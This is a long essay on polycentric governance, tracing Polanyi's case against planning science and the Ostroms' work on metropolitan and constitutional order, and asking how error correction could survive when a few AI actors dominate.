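# Polycentric governance: how many overlapping centers of decision learn and correct errors, and what this would require when a few AI actors dominate

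## Two disputes that produced the idea of polycentric order

Polycentric governance is rule by many centers of decision that are partly independent, overlap in what they govern, and adjust to one another under shared rules. Its opposite is an order in which one office has final authority. Political scientists have used the idea to study police departments, fisheries, groundwater and climate policy. Much of that work goes back to Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, an American couple who founded a research workshop at Indiana University in 1973. Elinor Ostrom received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009.

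The idea of polycentric order is older than the workshop and came out of two largely unrelated disputes. In the 1930s and 1940s, British scientists argued over whether society should plan scientific research. Around 1960, American scholars of city government argued over whether a metropolis with many small governments needed a single large one. In both disputes, critics saw the many separate bodies as disorderly and wanted someone to take charge. Their opponents replied that the critics had not looked closely enough at how those bodies dealt with one another.

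### The planning of science

In 1931 a Soviet delegation came to London for the International Congress of the History of Science. Jacobs (1997), in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*, traces a British movement to the ideas the delegates brought, and names as its leaders the zoologist Lancelot Hogben, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal and the journalist J. G. Crowther. They denied that pure and applied science were different. They held that research often answered practical social needs and always should. In their view, scientists should therefore give up the claim to follow their curiosity wherever it led, and work for a form of government that would direct research to the general benefit.

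A 1939 review of *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal's main book on the subject, picks out his complaints that universities and institutes did not coordinate their research and that biology was short of money. But Bernal wanted more than better coordination and funding. He wrote that science implies a "conscious control of the whole of social life" (Bernal, 1939). Clarke (2022) describes the wider "social relations of science" movement as an attempt to put the political economy of science in the hands of the public. A reviewer in The Spectator (1949) described Bernal's position as the view that modern research can be free and efficient only if it is planned democratically and, to some degree, centrally, which stops short of having a ministry dictate experiments.

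Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) became the movement's most persistent critic. He was a physical chemist from Budapest who left Berlin for the University of Manchester in 1933, after Hitler came to power. According to Nye's *Scientific Practice and Politics*, he had visited the Soviet Union four times by 1935. On the 1935 visit he met Nikolai Bukharin, one of the Soviet delegates of 1931. Beddelem reports that Bukharin told him a comprehensive plan for science was compatible with a limited academic freedom, but Polanyi disagreed. In 1939 Polanyi published a criticism of Bernal's book. The Oxford zoologist John Baker independently published another, and in 1940 Baker wrote to 49 scientists proposing a society to defend free research. Members of the resulting Society for Freedom in Science had to agree to five propositions, including that universities should let researchers choose their own problems.

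Accounts differ on how large the quarrel was. The Society for Freedom in Science (1953), in a partisan history of itself, described planning as a doctrine that had overcome all opposition, and complained that the journal *Nature* had refused to print the Society's statement of aims. The economist Friedrich Hayek, an ally of Polanyi's, also thought that the wider movement for economic planning, led by scientists and engineers, had captured public opinion. His *Planning, Science and Freedom* (1941) listed only "a small group of economists" as the opposition. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020), which is sympathetic to Bernal, calls the scientists' movement an informal network that most of the profession never joined. The Society had 224 members in 1953, fewer than half its wartime strength. So both groups were small and energetic, and each had reason to exaggerate its opposition.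 The dispute did not always prevent friendship, since the physicist Patrick Blackett argued for planning and remained Polanyi's friend for decades.

Soviet politicians backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the genetics that biologists elsewhere accepted, and after two conferences his supporters drove genetics out of Soviet science. The Society took this as proof that central control debases research, because politicians cannot judge scientific claims and the people who influence them are often schemers. The case does show a bad theory surviving because the only authority that counted supported it. But the Soviet Union was a dictatorship as well as a planned state, and Lysenko's critics risked more than losing their grants, so the case is weaker evidence against Bernal's democratic planning.

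Polanyi answered the planners by arguing that scientists coordinate their work by each responding to what the others have found. He used several names for this kind of order. In 1941, as Jacobs shows, he called it "dynamic order", like that of water settling in a jug, and contrasted it with the "planned order" of soldiers on parade. By 1948 he was writing of "spontaneous order". Festré (2019), in *Michael Polanyi's Vision of Economics*, finds the idea of polycentricity already present in the 1941 essay, but the word comes from *The Logic of Liberty*, Polanyi's 1951 collection.

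There Polanyi introduced it with an engineering problem, which Club Troppo's blog post *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020) reproduces. A frame of straight rods fastened together at joints is nailed to a wall by its top joint, a weight is hung from it, and the problem is to find the shape it takes. Every joint pulls on its neighbors and through them on all the rest, so computing the answer in one step means accounting for all the joints together. Polanyi called problems of this sort polycentric. They can be solved by successive approximation. For the frame, the solver treats all the joints but one as fixed, works out where that one would come to rest, and then does the same for the next. Each correction slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the solver keeps going round the joints until the answer is close enough. Polanyi called this "a perfect paradigm of coordination by independent mutual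 adjustments".

The picture shows how order can arise without a director, but not whether that order is good. In the comments under the post, the economist Paul Frijters accepted that the parts of a social system react to one another but asked why the result should be efficient. The frame settles where the forces balance, which is the right answer for a frame, but scientists, firms or governments could settle into a stable pattern that serves most people badly. Nicholas Gruen replied, rightly it seems, that the example shows only that polycentric coordination can be much better, and that the proof has to come from cases. Polanyi did not treat self-adjustment as a cure for everything either. He supported Keynes's policies for state action against unemployment, and in 1941 he recognized a proper role for planned order.

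### The metropolis with too many governments

The American dispute concerned cities that had outgrown their boundaries. A resident of greater Los Angeles lived under a city, a county, state and federal agencies, and often several special districts, which are local bodies set up for a single purpose such as supplying water or killing mosquitoes. Reformers objected to the duplicated functions and overlapping jurisdictions. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, summarized the reformers' complaint as "too many governments and not enough government". The reformers wanted to merge the units into larger ones, ideally under a single dominant center.

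That summary comes from the reformers' opponents and is a little unkind. The reformers' complaint had substance, and the three writers conceded some of it. No single city in southern California could control the region's smog. A town that made its factories pay for cleaner air would put them at a disadvantage against factories in the next town, so each town could excuse its inaction by pointing to its neighbors.

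They called the single metropolitan government "Gargantua", after the giant in Rabelais. They took the name from the political scientist Robert Wood, who in 1958 had applied it to a unified metropolitan government, or at least a regional superstructure tending that way. The joke shows where their sympathies lay, although they denied that they were championing small units against big ones. They claimed that different services call for different scales.

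The three proposed to call the existing arrangement a "polycentric political system", meaning one with many centers of decision that are formally independent of each other. They held that whether such centers actually act independently or depend on one another has to be observed in each case. In their view, the governments formed a system to the extent that they took account of each other when they competed, made contracts and joint undertakings, and had some means of settling conflicts, such as the courts. Where that happened, behavior across the metropolis might be coherent and even predictable. The reformers had inferred chaos from a map of boundaries, which doesn't show whether governments coordinate in these ways.

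The paper appears again in Ostrom (1991), in *The Meaning of American Federalism*. Its fullest example is how the Los Angeles region managed its water without a metropolitan government. Los Angeles built the first major aqueduct into the region on its own, then required neighboring areas that wanted the water to join the city and give up their separate governments. This caused so much opposition that nobody could undertake another such project without the consent of the other communities. To get the next supply, from the Colorado River, the cities bargained through a league of municipalities and formed a joint Metropolitan Water District, which built the aqueduct. State courts settled disputes between towns over pumping from the same underground basin.

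It is a good example, but it was chosen by people who wanted to make the point, and it does not show that a merged government would have brought the water more slowly or at greater cost. The three writers acknowledged that, in general, nobody can judge in advance whether a polycentric system or a single jurisdiction will work better. They also noticed that local officials who feared that the state would step in tended to negotiate in secret and suppress information about where they disagreed. This secrecy is a serious drawback if the advantage of many governments is that they can learn from each other's results.

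The notes to the 1961 paper do not cite Polanyi. The writers said they used "polycentric" for want of a better term and had considered "multinucleated", so they may well have arrived at the word on their own. The two lines of thought met later, and Festré credits the Ostroms with bringing the concept into the study of governance.

### The basic terms

A *center of decision* is a body that can make and carry out decisions about certain people, places or activities without another body's permission. Those people, places or activities are its *jurisdiction*. A family choosing its supper is a center of decision, and a lifeguard's jurisdiction includes the swimming pool but not the car park. Jurisdictions *overlap* when they have some people, places or activities in common, as when a restaurant kitchen has to satisfy both the health inspector and the fire inspector.

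An order is *monocentric* when one office or body has final authority over making, enforcing and changing the rules, as in a household where one parent makes every rule and hears every appeal. It is *polycentric* when many centers act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. In a street market, for example, stallholders set their own prices in response to their neighbors' prices, and all are bound by the market's rules.

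The other terms describe what the centers have to deal with. In a chapter printed alongside the 1961 paper, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom sorted goods by whether a supplier can keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread meets both conditions, and a shop can sell it. A *public good*, such as a weather forecast, is hard to keep anyone from using, and one person can use it without leaving less for others. People who will benefit anyway are tempted to let others pay, so public goods usually need a body with the power to tax. A *common-pool resource* is just as hard to keep people from using, but each person's use leaves less for others. Fish in the sea are the usual example. These differences are matters of degree. A road is close to a public good at dawn, but much less so at rush hour, when each car leaves less room for the others.

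A *spillover* is a harm or benefit from one center's decision that falls on people outside that center. Smoke from a neighbor's barbecue is a spillover, and so is the sewage a city discharges just downstream of its boundary, where the people affected have no vote in the city.

*Provision* means deciding on a public service and paying for it, and *production* means making or delivering it. Parents who hire a caterer for a birthday party provide the meal, and the caterer produces it. The city of Lakewood, near Los Angeles, separated the two in government after it incorporated in 1954. Under what became known as the Lakewood Plan, new cities bought services from the county, which set prices for such things as one police car on continuous patrol with its supporting staff. A city could also do the work itself, or hire a private firm to sweep the streets. A small town could therefore decide what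 policing it wanted without running a police force.

### What the two disputes left open

In a monocentric order, a mistake can last as long as the one authority holds to it, as Soviet geneticists found. Where there are many centers, one may act differently, and comparing the results may expose the mistake. But the centers may also copy one another's errors, hide their results, or shift the harm from a bad decision onto people outside their boundaries. When do many centers find and correct mistakes that one center would keep? And do they still do so when only a few centers dominate, as they do now that a handful of companies and governments control the most advanced AI?

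Neither dispute shows what polycentric governance would require when a few AI actors dominate, and both give some cause for caution. Polanyi's case for mutual adjustment rested largely on the number of units to be coordinated. According to Jacobs, he thought that planning was usually the more efficient way to order a small group of units, and that self-adjustment was the only way to order a very large one. His argument therefore gives little help where the units are few. Los Angeles was only one of many governments in its region, but while it alone controlled the imported water, it could make its neighbors choose between going without that water and ceasing to exist as separate cities.

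## Polanyi's argument that science coordinates itself

By 1962 the British campaign to plan science had largely died away. Michael Polanyi thought people had given up on planning mostly out of disillusion, and he wrote *The Republic of Science*, an essay published that year, to put the case for free science on firmer ground. He explains persuasively how scientists who choose their own problems still coordinate their work. His claim that no other arrangement could advance science faster is much harder to defend.

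### Peas and a jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate their work through *mutual adjustment*, in which each changes his plans in response to what the others have done. He began by comparing them with a group of women shelling peas, who are not coordinating their work because they would shell just as many peas in separate rooms. Scientists working in isolation could go on for a while with the problems that existing knowledge suggests, but they would soon run out, because good new problems come from other people's results.

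He then imagined a very large jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among them would be useless, because few pieces in any one helper's pile would fit together. Giving each helper a full set would be little faster than having the best helper work alone. Having many helpers speeds up the work only when they all work on the same puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever somebody fits a piece, everyone else can see what might go next to it, and whoever spots the next piece first puts it in.

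Scientists see each other's work through publication. Polanyi thought of the market as a special case of the same process, in which buyers and sellers adjust to prices as scientists adjust to papers. Prices also reward people for economizing, whereas scientists look to their profession's standards of good work, so those standards have to provide some of the incentive that money provides in a market. Scientists cannot respond to results they cannot see, so the argument does not carry over to researchers who keep their results secret, as AI developers often do.

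The puzzle makes self-coordination look easier than it is in science, because a puzzle has one correct picture, anyone can tell at a glance whether a piece fits, and the helpers all want the same thing. Polanyi also said that putting the helpers under a single authority would reduce the group to what that one person could do. This is true if the authority chooses every move, but a foreman could ask one helper to look after the sky and another the edges, and leave the rest to them. Polanyi's own description of an effective group has each helper watching a particular section and a particular lot of pieces, and he does not say who assigned them. The puzzle is a good argument against directing research step by step, but a weaker one against setting broad priorities, which is closer to what Bernal's more moderate supporters wanted.

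### How specialists come to share a standard

Nobody can see at a glance whether a piece of research fits, so scientists have to judge it. Polanyi listed three tests they apply.

The test of plausibility keeps out cranks and frauds, but also sincere work that conflicts too sharply with what scientists currently believe. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society, published experiments that seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could give it energies of up to a hundred electron volts. Polanyi wrote that this, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of atomic fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but none of them thought they were worth repeating.

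Scientific value depends on how accurate a contribution is, how much it matters to the rest of the subject, and how interesting its subject matter is in itself. Polanyi thought that the accuracy and scope of physics made up for the dullness of inanimate things, while biology was less precise but studied more exciting things, living creatures. He measured originality by how much a discovery surprises other scientists. The discovery of Neptune was highly original by this test, though it had no great importance for the rest of astronomy.

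The standards of plausibility and scientific value push scientists to conform, while the standard of originality rewards dissent. Polanyi thought science needed this tension. Scientists teach the accepted view so that newcomers will know enough to overturn parts of it. Planck's quantum theory of 1900 took eleven years to win final acceptance, and about thirty years later Planck's standing was approaching Newton's.

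Polanyi believed that the physicists had missed nothing by ignoring Rayleigh. But at the time, physicists ignoring a true result would have behaved the same way. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work for a while. He thought scientists had to run this risk, because without a strong common opinion the journals would fill with trash and appointments would go to people with political or business connections.

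Polanyi also had to explain who holds this opinion, since no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science. His answer was that each scientist can judge work in his own specialty and in the areas next to it, so his competence overlaps with that of his neighbors. An astronomer may be unable to judge a medical paper, but he can judge some physics, some physicists can judge chemistry, and some chemists can judge work on drugs. Polanyi called these *overlapping neighborhoods*, and he believed that the chains they form carry the same standards from astronomy to medicine. On this account, each scientist holds only a fragment of scientific opinion and trusts other scientists for the rest.

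The republic of science involves a good deal of authority. Scientists decide who gets appointments, which papers journals publish and what textbooks teach. But they exercise this authority over one another, and a fully trained scientist has no superior. In terms of polycentric governance, professional standards are the general system of rules, which the members both obey and enforce. Polanyi said that such a society does not offer especially wide private freedoms. In *A Free Society*, Goodman interprets him as defending free institutions as communities dedicated to particular ideals, and as rejecting the idea that a free society should be neutral about values. In a footnote, Polanyi suggested that overlapping competences might also help to weigh the claims of thousands of government departments against each other. He did not develop the idea, and Vincent Ostrom later extended his thinking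 to government.

Polanyi gave no evidence that standards are uniform across science. Small differences between scientists in neighboring fields could add up over a long chain of fields, so that those at its two ends judge very differently. Shared standards are also a danger where they do spread, because if scientists take most of their beliefs on trust, mistakes can spread along the same chains as sound judgments.

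### How many relations a director can adjust

In a 1948 essay, reprinted in *The Logic of Liberty*, Polanyi had also made a numerical argument against central direction of economies. *Michael Polanyi's Critique of Economic Planning* (Bíró 2021) traces how he moved towards it. He first criticized the public emotion behind planning, and later argued that a planned economy was unmanageable and even logically impossible.

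Polanyi's argument depends on the *span of control*, a management term for the number of relations that one authority can keep adjusted. According to P2P Foundation's *Michael Polanyi on Self-Organization and Polycentricity*, he used a series of graphs to argue that a corporate authority has a much shorter span than a self-adjusting system. He argued that an economy of *n* productive units needs *n* times as many adjustments in a given time as a central authority could make, so replacing the market with a single authority over 100,000 firms would cut the rate of adjustment to about one hundred-thousandth of its previous level.

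A director would have a staff, but whether a staff solves the problem depends on which firms have to deal with each other. Suppose, using illustrative figures that are not Polanyi's, that 78,125 firms stand under a pyramid of officials, each with five subordinates. The pyramid then has seven levels of officials, with 15,625 at the lowest. Suppose also that each firm and each official can handle *R* dealings a day, such as agreeing how much steel one firm will send another. Without the officials, the firms can settle about 39,000*R* dealings a day, since each dealing takes up the attention of two firms.

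In the pyramid, a dealing between two firms has to go up to the lowest official who is over both. If firms deal with one another at random, four-fifths of the dealings will be between firms in different main branches, and only the director at the top can settle those. He can settle *R* a day, so the whole system can settle at most 1.25*R*. The firms could settle about 31,000 times as many on their own. If every firm instead deals only with firms under the same lowest official, those officials can settle 15,625*R* dealings a day, and the firms on their own could settle only two and a half times as many.

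Polanyi's arithmetic is therefore roughly right when any part of the work might affect any other part, but badly wrong when the work divides into nearly separate parts. A sensible director would try to group the firms so that most dealings stayed inside a group, but he would need to know beforehand which firms will have to deal with each other.

Scientists often cannot know what practical uses their discoveries will have. Polanyi recalled a BBC program in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell were asked about the technical uses of relativity and could not think of any. The atomic bomb exploded within months. Einstein could not have foreseen it when he began, because at least a dozen other major discoveries had to come first. This is a strong example for basic research. But a large government project with a fixed aim built the bomb, and Polanyi said he was setting aside work done in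 government and industrial laboratories. His claim that one can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but not shape it therefore applies only to research done outside those laboratories.

### Whether computers remove the limit

An official can attend to only a few dealings a day, but a computer can handle many at once. If the problem with central direction is the director's limited attention, better computers should solve it.

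Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compares a computerized planner with a simulated market in artificial economies of 150 sectors. The planner starts with an estimate of what people want, *d*, and a table, *A*, of how much of each sector's product the other sectors use up. It then calculates the total output *x* that satisfies *x = Ax + d*, so that each sector makes enough for both industry and the public. Each sector's output depends on the others, as in Polanyi's frame of jointed rods, but in a separate test with 2,600 sectors, the calculation took less than a hundredth of a second. Fernández Salguero concludes that computing power is not what limits planning.

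The planner also did far better than the market on a score that combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption. Lower scores were better. In five test economies, the planner averaged 0.110, compared with 0.313 for the market and 0.270 for a version of the market with extra protection against shortages.

This result does not show that planning is better, and Fernández Salguero doesn't claim that it does. The simulation scatters 140 firms at random over 150 sectors and lets no new firms in, so in a typical economy about two-fifths of the sectors have no producer. The planner receives the table *A* and the capacity of every sector, while the market firms don't use the table. The program also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so the planner cannot lose points for them. Despite the paper's title, Fernández Salguero says the simulation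 does not test polycentric planning in Elinor Ostrom's sense, because its regions have no budgets and make no decisions of their own.

Even a fair version of this contest would settle only part of the question, because nobody in the simulation discovers anything. A failure to innovate appears only as a penalty in the score, and the planner never has to find out that a product or technique is possible. Polanyi's arithmetic concerned the number of relations, which is no longer much of an obstacle once someone has measured them and put them in a table. But scientists cannot tabulate which results will bear on which others until they have done the work. On this point, the jigsaw puzzle, whose solution nobody knows in advance, is a better argument than the arithmetic.

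A machine with sound judgment in every field would be a more serious challenge to Polanyi's argument, because he relies on overlapping neighborhoods to make up for the narrowness of human expertise. But if all of science came to rely on one such machine, there would be nobody outside it to correct its mistakes.

### The Royal Society's list of neglected subjects

Polanyi had a test case for central coordination. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on government money for British universities, sent the Royal Society a memorandum on the balanced development of science. The physicist Sir Charles Darwin, who signed it, worried that universities filled their posts according to fashion, and that nobody was coordinating the "rare" subjects that only one or two places in the country needed to teach. He asked the Society's specialist committees to list the subjects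 that deserved preference, and to repeat this at intervals.

Polanyi thought this was pointless and told one of the Society's secretaries, Sir Alfred Egerton, so in a letter. He argued that universities should hire the most eminent person they could attract, whatever that person's specialty. His example was the chair of physics at Manchester, which had gone in turn to Schuster, Rutherford, W. L. Bragg and Blackett. Each worked in what was then a rare subject, from Schuster's spectroscopy to Blackett's cosmic rays, and the university had hired them all without a list. Polanyi thought new subjects would get the recognition they deserved as able people moved into them.

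The committees met anyway, and Polanyi helped to draw up the list for chemistry, which he found vague and trivial. Darwin himself called the reports "rather disappointing". The exercise ended a year after it began, with a circular to university heads that recommended seven new schools of research but did not explain how they should fit in with existing work. One proposal was for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry, ever mentioned it to him.

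He drew from this the sweeping conclusion that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the way new fields emerge by themselves. He wrote that the Royal Society had now demonstrated this, and likened it to the principles about what is impossible on which physics rests.

This one episode is limited evidence. The account comes from Polanyi, who was among those arguing against the lists. More importantly, the Society could only advise. It had no money to attach to its seven recommendations and no power over appointments, so the universities could ignore it without penalty. We can learn little from the affair about what would have happened if the Grants Committee had paid for the new schools. No one checked afterwards whether the listed subjects had really been neglected, or whether British science suffered for it.

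The episode does support a narrower claim, that no small group can survey the whole of science. Some of the country's best-qualified scientists tried to identify the gaps and came up with little that was definite. But some committee members feared that Polanyi's rule would draw too many people into fashionable subjects, and he never quite answered them. A subject with no posts will produce few eminent candidates, so a university that always hires the most eminent may never notice it.

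### When the best person for the job stays away

Polanyi wrote that free science is the most efficient possible so long as each scientist makes the best contribution he can, and one that nobody else could improve on. This condition assumes most of what he needed to prove.

Scientists who each make a sensible choice may still choose badly as a group. Suppose there are two approaches to curing a disease, one with a 60 percent chance of success and the other with a 40 percent chance, and a few laboratories are enough to explore either. If every laboratory picks the more promising approach, the chance of a cure is 60 percent. If some pursue the other, and the two outcomes are independent, the chance rises to 76 percent. Polanyi's test of originality partly addresses this problem. Scientists get little credit for a discovery that surprises no one, so some of them have a reason to leave a crowded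 line of research. A director could order some laboratories to switch, but only if he knew that both approaches existed. Whether credit moves enough scientists to where they are needed would have to be tested against evidence.

Some of the best evidence comes from fields that lost a famous scientist. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used the wording and subject keywords of papers to define the 3,076 small fields in which these scientists worked, and compared them with similar fields whose eminent scientists had not died.

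After a star died, the star's former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the field than the comparison would predict. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more, which fully offset the collaborators' decline within five years. Most of these outsiders were new to the field. They worked on its main questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere. The increase was largest among the most influential work. The number of outsiders' papers in the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number of their least cited papers did not increase.

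So some people could have contributed to these fields earlier but had stayed out. The stars do not seem to have blocked them directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three more edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Weaker evidence suggests that a star's allies could keep a field closed after the star died. After the deaths of very eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 percent where few of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, but there was no clear rise where more of them had.

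This is awkward for Polanyi, who knew that some scientists have more authority than others but insisted that the authority remained mutual. The puzzle is solved fastest if the person best able to take the next step takes it, and in these fields that person sometimes waited until a star scientist died. Still, the fields were renewed, by people from other fields where the star's authority did not reach. There might have been fewer such people if a single hierarchy had covered all the life sciences.

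The findings also do not show how much science as a whole lost. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's field replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Their papers mostly added to earlier ideas without overturning them, so the study does not show that stars protected false theories. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a gatekeeper may help a young field by holding it to common methods, and they decline to draw policy conclusions.

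### Few funders or many

Polanyi made another claim that is important for any theory of many centers. He wrote that it makes no difference whether research money comes from public or private sources, or from a few funders or many, so long as scientific opinion guides each grant. If all funders follow the same sound opinion, they will pick the most promising people and subjects, however many funders there are.

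Polanyi's essay gives a reason to doubt that the condition would survive with only one large funder. After the war, the British state took over much of the cost of expanding the universities. In July 1946 the vice-chancellors said they would welcome more guidance from the government. Polanyi reports that the statement had no effect and was hardly remembered, because universities went on competing for the best candidates. But he also admits that they increasingly competed for the Treasury's approval, and that the result largely settled the framework within which each could work. A single funder may choose to leave scientific opinion in charge, but nothing requires it to.

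Studies of research funding mostly examine how many scientists should share the money, which is a separate question from how many bodies should hand it out. One funder can support thousands of small projects, and twenty funders can all back the same professor. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles on whether it is better to give large sums to a few elite scientists or smaller sums to many, and examined 92 of them closely. In an article for Research Professional News, the reviewers described the results as "not clear-cut" and said that many of the studies had conceptual weaknesses. One study that came down against concentration was Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, which found that extra money produces less and less additional research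 as more of it goes to the same people.

Denmark comes closer to testing Polanyi's argument because it has several public and private funders. In *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, Madsen and Aagaard (2020) found that a small group of researchers and topics received a very large share of the money. They think the likely causes include the funders' overlapping priorities, their emphasis on excellence when judging applications, and their lack of coordination.

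In one sense this supports Polanyi, since funders that all follow the same opinion make much the same decisions, however many funders there are. But he assumed those decisions would be good. If they are not, having many funders provides little protection. Suppose each of five funders has an 80 percent chance of rejecting an unorthodox project that deserves support. The chance that all five reject it is about 33 percent if they judge independently, but close to 80 percent if they all rely on the same experts and criteria.

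The Danish funders also seem to have distributed money more like the women shelling peas than the helpers around the jigsaw puzzle, who responded to what the others had done. Each funder may have had good reasons to back a leading researcher, but if none of them takes account of what the others have already given, many of the same people can apply to every funder with the same strong record and win each time.

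## What makes a political order polycentric

Vincent Ostrom (1972) argued in *Polycentricity* that whether a collection of governments forms a polycentric order depends on who can enforce rules against whom. A metropolis may have dozens of governments, but we can't tell from the number whether one person gives orders to all of them, or what happens when one of them breaks the law. Similarly, counting Denmark's research funders tells us little about how independently they decide.

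### What the 1961 paper had left out

Ostrom was partly answering critics of the article on metropolitan government he had written with Tiebout and Warren. Some had called it a market model and dismissed it as an inappropriate analogy. Others had read it as a defense of the status quo. He denied both charges, but accepted that their responses had exposed serious weaknesses and that the task was "more difficult than we had realized".

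The main weakness was that the three writers had said little about who makes or enforces the rules that bind the governments themselves, though they had mentioned courts as a way of settling conflicts. They had treated government as a supplier of services such as water and policing. Ostrom now credited Polanyi with seeing that independent units need a general system of rules within which to adjust to one another.

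A region with many governments needs law that binds the governments themselves, and somebody able to enforce it, because no superior can order a town to stop dumping sewage on its neighbor. Merging the governments removes this need. The departments of a single government take orders from their superiors, so the law mainly has to deal with private people and associations.

The reformers' plan was simpler in this respect, but Ostrom thought command had its own defects. Leaders have more to attend to than they can manage, and their subordinates bias their reports to please them. As leaders lose control, something like a polycentric order may develop inside the hierarchy. Ostrom regarded this as closer to corruption than to self-government, and wanted to know whether people could design a polycentric order.

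### Who may make, enforce and change the law

Ostrom defined a polycentric political system as one in which many officials and bodies have limited and fairly independent powers to determine, enforce and alter legal relationships, and none of them holds the final monopoly of legitimate force. In a monocentric system, a single office or body has the power to do these things and holds that monopoly. Legal relationships concern who may do what to whom, such as whether a factory may discharge waste into a river and whether the people downstream can make it stop.

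A polycentric system differs from others in that the people who enforce rules are also subject to rules that others can enforce against them. It does not require everyone to have equal power. Enforcing laws requires that somebody be able to punish others, so Ostrom thought that every political system must distribute power unequally.

The difference between monocentric and polycentric systems is also a matter of degree. A police department usually has a chain of command, even when it belongs to one of fifty small cities. A mainly monocentric state may leave some matters, such as trade, to people who adjust to one another.

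Ostrom compared politics in a polycentric system to a series of simultaneous games, in which a move in one may also be a move in the others. A mayor who hires the county to police her city is bargaining with the county, but also giving voters a reason to keep or remove her, and perhaps the police union a reason to sue.

### What people have to organize for themselves

Polanyi used "spontaneous" as another word for polycentric. Ostrom took this to mean that the people in the order have their own reasons to build it and keep it going. He looked for these reasons at three levels.

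*Entry and exit.* People must be able to set up new centers and to join or leave existing ones. Anyone can start buying or selling in a simple market, but public goods usually need a body with the power to tax, so people must also be able to create one. Ostrom called people who create such bodies public entrepreneurs. He imagined general laws that would let residents found a body, write its charter, and later merge or dissolve it, much as company law lets people found firms.

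People also need a reason to enforce the rules. Traders who deal with each other regularly often set up their own arbitration because it costs them less than going to court. Ostrom observed that professional societies and organized crime do the same. The example of organized crime is a warning that people can build effective enforcement for almost any purpose.

People must be able to revise rules that stop working when conditions change. To do this sensibly, they need to know roughly what effects a given rule has. Ostrom hoped, optimistically, that political science would soon supply this knowledge. Revision is also the most important level for correcting mistakes. For example, cities that can copy each other's better policies but cannot change a tax rule that rewards bad ones will correct only small errors.

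Ostrom argued that public services can be polycentric only if many other parts of the political order are too, including the courts. A judge in such an order is politically independent, but has to support each judgment with facts and reasons that appeal judges and other lawyers can examine. This scrutiny works only if lawyers largely agree on basic concepts and on what counts as a good argument. The courts therefore depend on a shared professional standard, as scientists do in Polanyi's account.

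### How anyone can enforce a constitution

On Ostrom's reading, Polanyi thought that courts could be polycentric but assumed that some small group must hold ultimate governing authority. Ostrom wanted to show that this was unnecessary. To do so, he had to explain how a constitution could bind the people who govern. Enforcing rules is the government's job, so a constitution seems to require the government to enforce rules against itself. Ostrom, citing Rousseau, compared this to expecting a man to enforce a contract he has made with himself.

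Thomas Hobbes held that a commonwealth with one system of law needs some person or body with the final authority to make, enforce and change it. This sovereign is the source of the law and so cannot be subject to it. In 1832 the English legal philosopher John Austin reached a similar conclusion. He classed constitutional law as "positive morality", meaning it can express what people think rulers ought to do, but nobody can enforce it.

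Ostrom agreed with both of them about states with a single center of authority, but he denied that every state has to have one. Where several bodies hold power independently, each can enforce limits on the others, so none has to enforce the limits on its own power. For example, if a governor unlawfully closes a newspaper, a court can order him to reopen it and the legislature can refuse him money.

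Ostrom found the design for such a government in *The Federalist*, the essays in which Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended the proposed American constitution. The constitution divides powers among separate bodies, and each can block some of what the others do. No government can change the constitution on its own authority. State and federal governments overlap, so a person who gets no remedy from one can try the other. Individuals can assert their rights against officials in court. He added that some citizens must be willing to break a law they believe is unconstitutional, and to accept the punishment if the courts disagree.

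He therefore warned that replacing a polycentric system with a single hierarchy would mean giving up an enforceable constitution, and that "liberty" and "justice" might then become empty words.

No law can compel a body that has the last word on every law, so the logic is sound, but the warning is stronger than this logic supports. In Britain, Parliament has long been legally supreme, yet courts regularly rule against ministers, and governments leave office when they lose elections. Ostrom could fairly reply that independent courts and rival parties are themselves elements of polycentricity. But then a country can have a good deal of polycentricity without a constitution that binds its legislature.

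Dividing the government is also not enough to make a constitution effective. From the 1890s to the 1960s, the southern American states kept most of their Black citizens from voting, although the Fifteenth Amendment had forbidden racial discrimination in voting since 1870. The courts, Congress and the president could each have acted to enforce the amendment, but none of them had to, and for decades they did little. Southern senators blocked bills that would have enforced it, using the kind of blocking power that Ostrom relied on to protect liberty. Ostrom called a divided structure "necessary but insufficient", and followed Madison in worrying that one coalition might capture all the parts.

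### Structure, process and outcome

In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis (2016), a political scientist who formerly directed the Ostroms' workshop, defines polycentric governance by its structure, process and outcome. The structure has many centers of decision with overlapping jurisdictions. In the process, these centers adjust to one another and often set up new joint arrangements. The outcome is a lasting social order in which people do things at whatever scale is efficient, and which protects their capacity to govern themselves, including individual liberty and considerable autonomy for minorities.

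His centers can be governments, but also companies, professional associations, charities, or informal groups that act together without any power to compel their members. He also wants researchers to consider latent groups, which are people who share an interest but have not organized. A list of existing organizations would leave them out, even if most of the harm from those organizations' decisions fell on them.

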